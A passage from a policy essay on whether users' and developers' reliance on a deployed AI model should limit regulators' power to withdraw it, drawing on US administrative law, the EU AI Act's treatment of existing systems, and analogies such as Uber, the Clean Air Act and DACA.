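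Under this doctrine, an agency that changes its policy has to consider who relied on the old one, how heavily, and whether the reasons for the change outweigh the disruption. OpenAI is a private company, so it didn't apply to GPT-4o. The doctrine may not have protected Fable's users either, because Congress exempted most decisions under the export control statute from the ordinary rules on judicial review. Legion argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the department's powers.

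If a court did consider reliance, the strongest claim would be that companies relied on the Commerce Department's earlier advice, rather than on Fable itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software is not an export. Companies had organised their foreign staff and customers around that advice for years, and the June order departed from it without explanation.

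### Whether developers can create their own entitlement

If having many users protects a model from being withdrawn, companies have a reason to get people using it before anyone can object. Suppose losing a model costs each user $5 in time and trouble. With 200 million users, the total is $1 billion, the amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe in Anthropic's draft bill. A regulator who compared only these two figures would let a developer offset a catastrophe by signing up enough customers. Having more users may also increase the danger, since more people could misuse the model.

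Uber used its customers in this way in 2015, when New York's mayor proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing services. The company added a feature to its app that showed the long waits passengers would face, and the city dropped the plan. New York did impose a cap in 2018, but by then Uber had had three more years to grow.

The EU AI Act protects some AI systems already in use more than others. Its bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, apply to existing systems as well as new ones. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while newer models had to comply from the start. High-risk systems already on the market are exempt until someone changes them significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

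A developer can retire a general-purpose model before the two-year deadline and never have to make it comply. GPT-4o, for example, lasted only 21 months in ChatGPT. The open-ended exemption for high-risk systems gives developers a stronger incentive to launch early and a reason not to improve old products afterwards. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 created this problem with coal power stations by imposing stricter standards on new plants than on existing ones, and owners kept many old plants running for decades.

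One answer is to treat the developer's reliance on the model differently from its customers'. American zoning boards generally refuse to excuse landowners from the rules because of hardships they created themselves, such as by putting up a building without permission. Similarly, a developer that releases a model despite known doubts about its safety has little right to complain about its wasted investment. Customers who didn't know about those doubts have a better claim, though mainly to notice, help with switching and perhaps compensation. If the developer had to pay their switching costs, signing up more customers quickly would increase its liability as well as its political support.

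Advance notice helps little when a model is so dangerous that it must be withdrawn the same day. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June order partly because acting after release disrupts customers everywhere. That is a good argument for settling doubts before release, when nobody depends on the model yet. Regulators could also approve models for a fixed period, so that customers would know from the start that they might lose them. This would make relying on a model less reasonable but wouldn't prevent it, since people built their lives around DACA permits even though these expired every two years.
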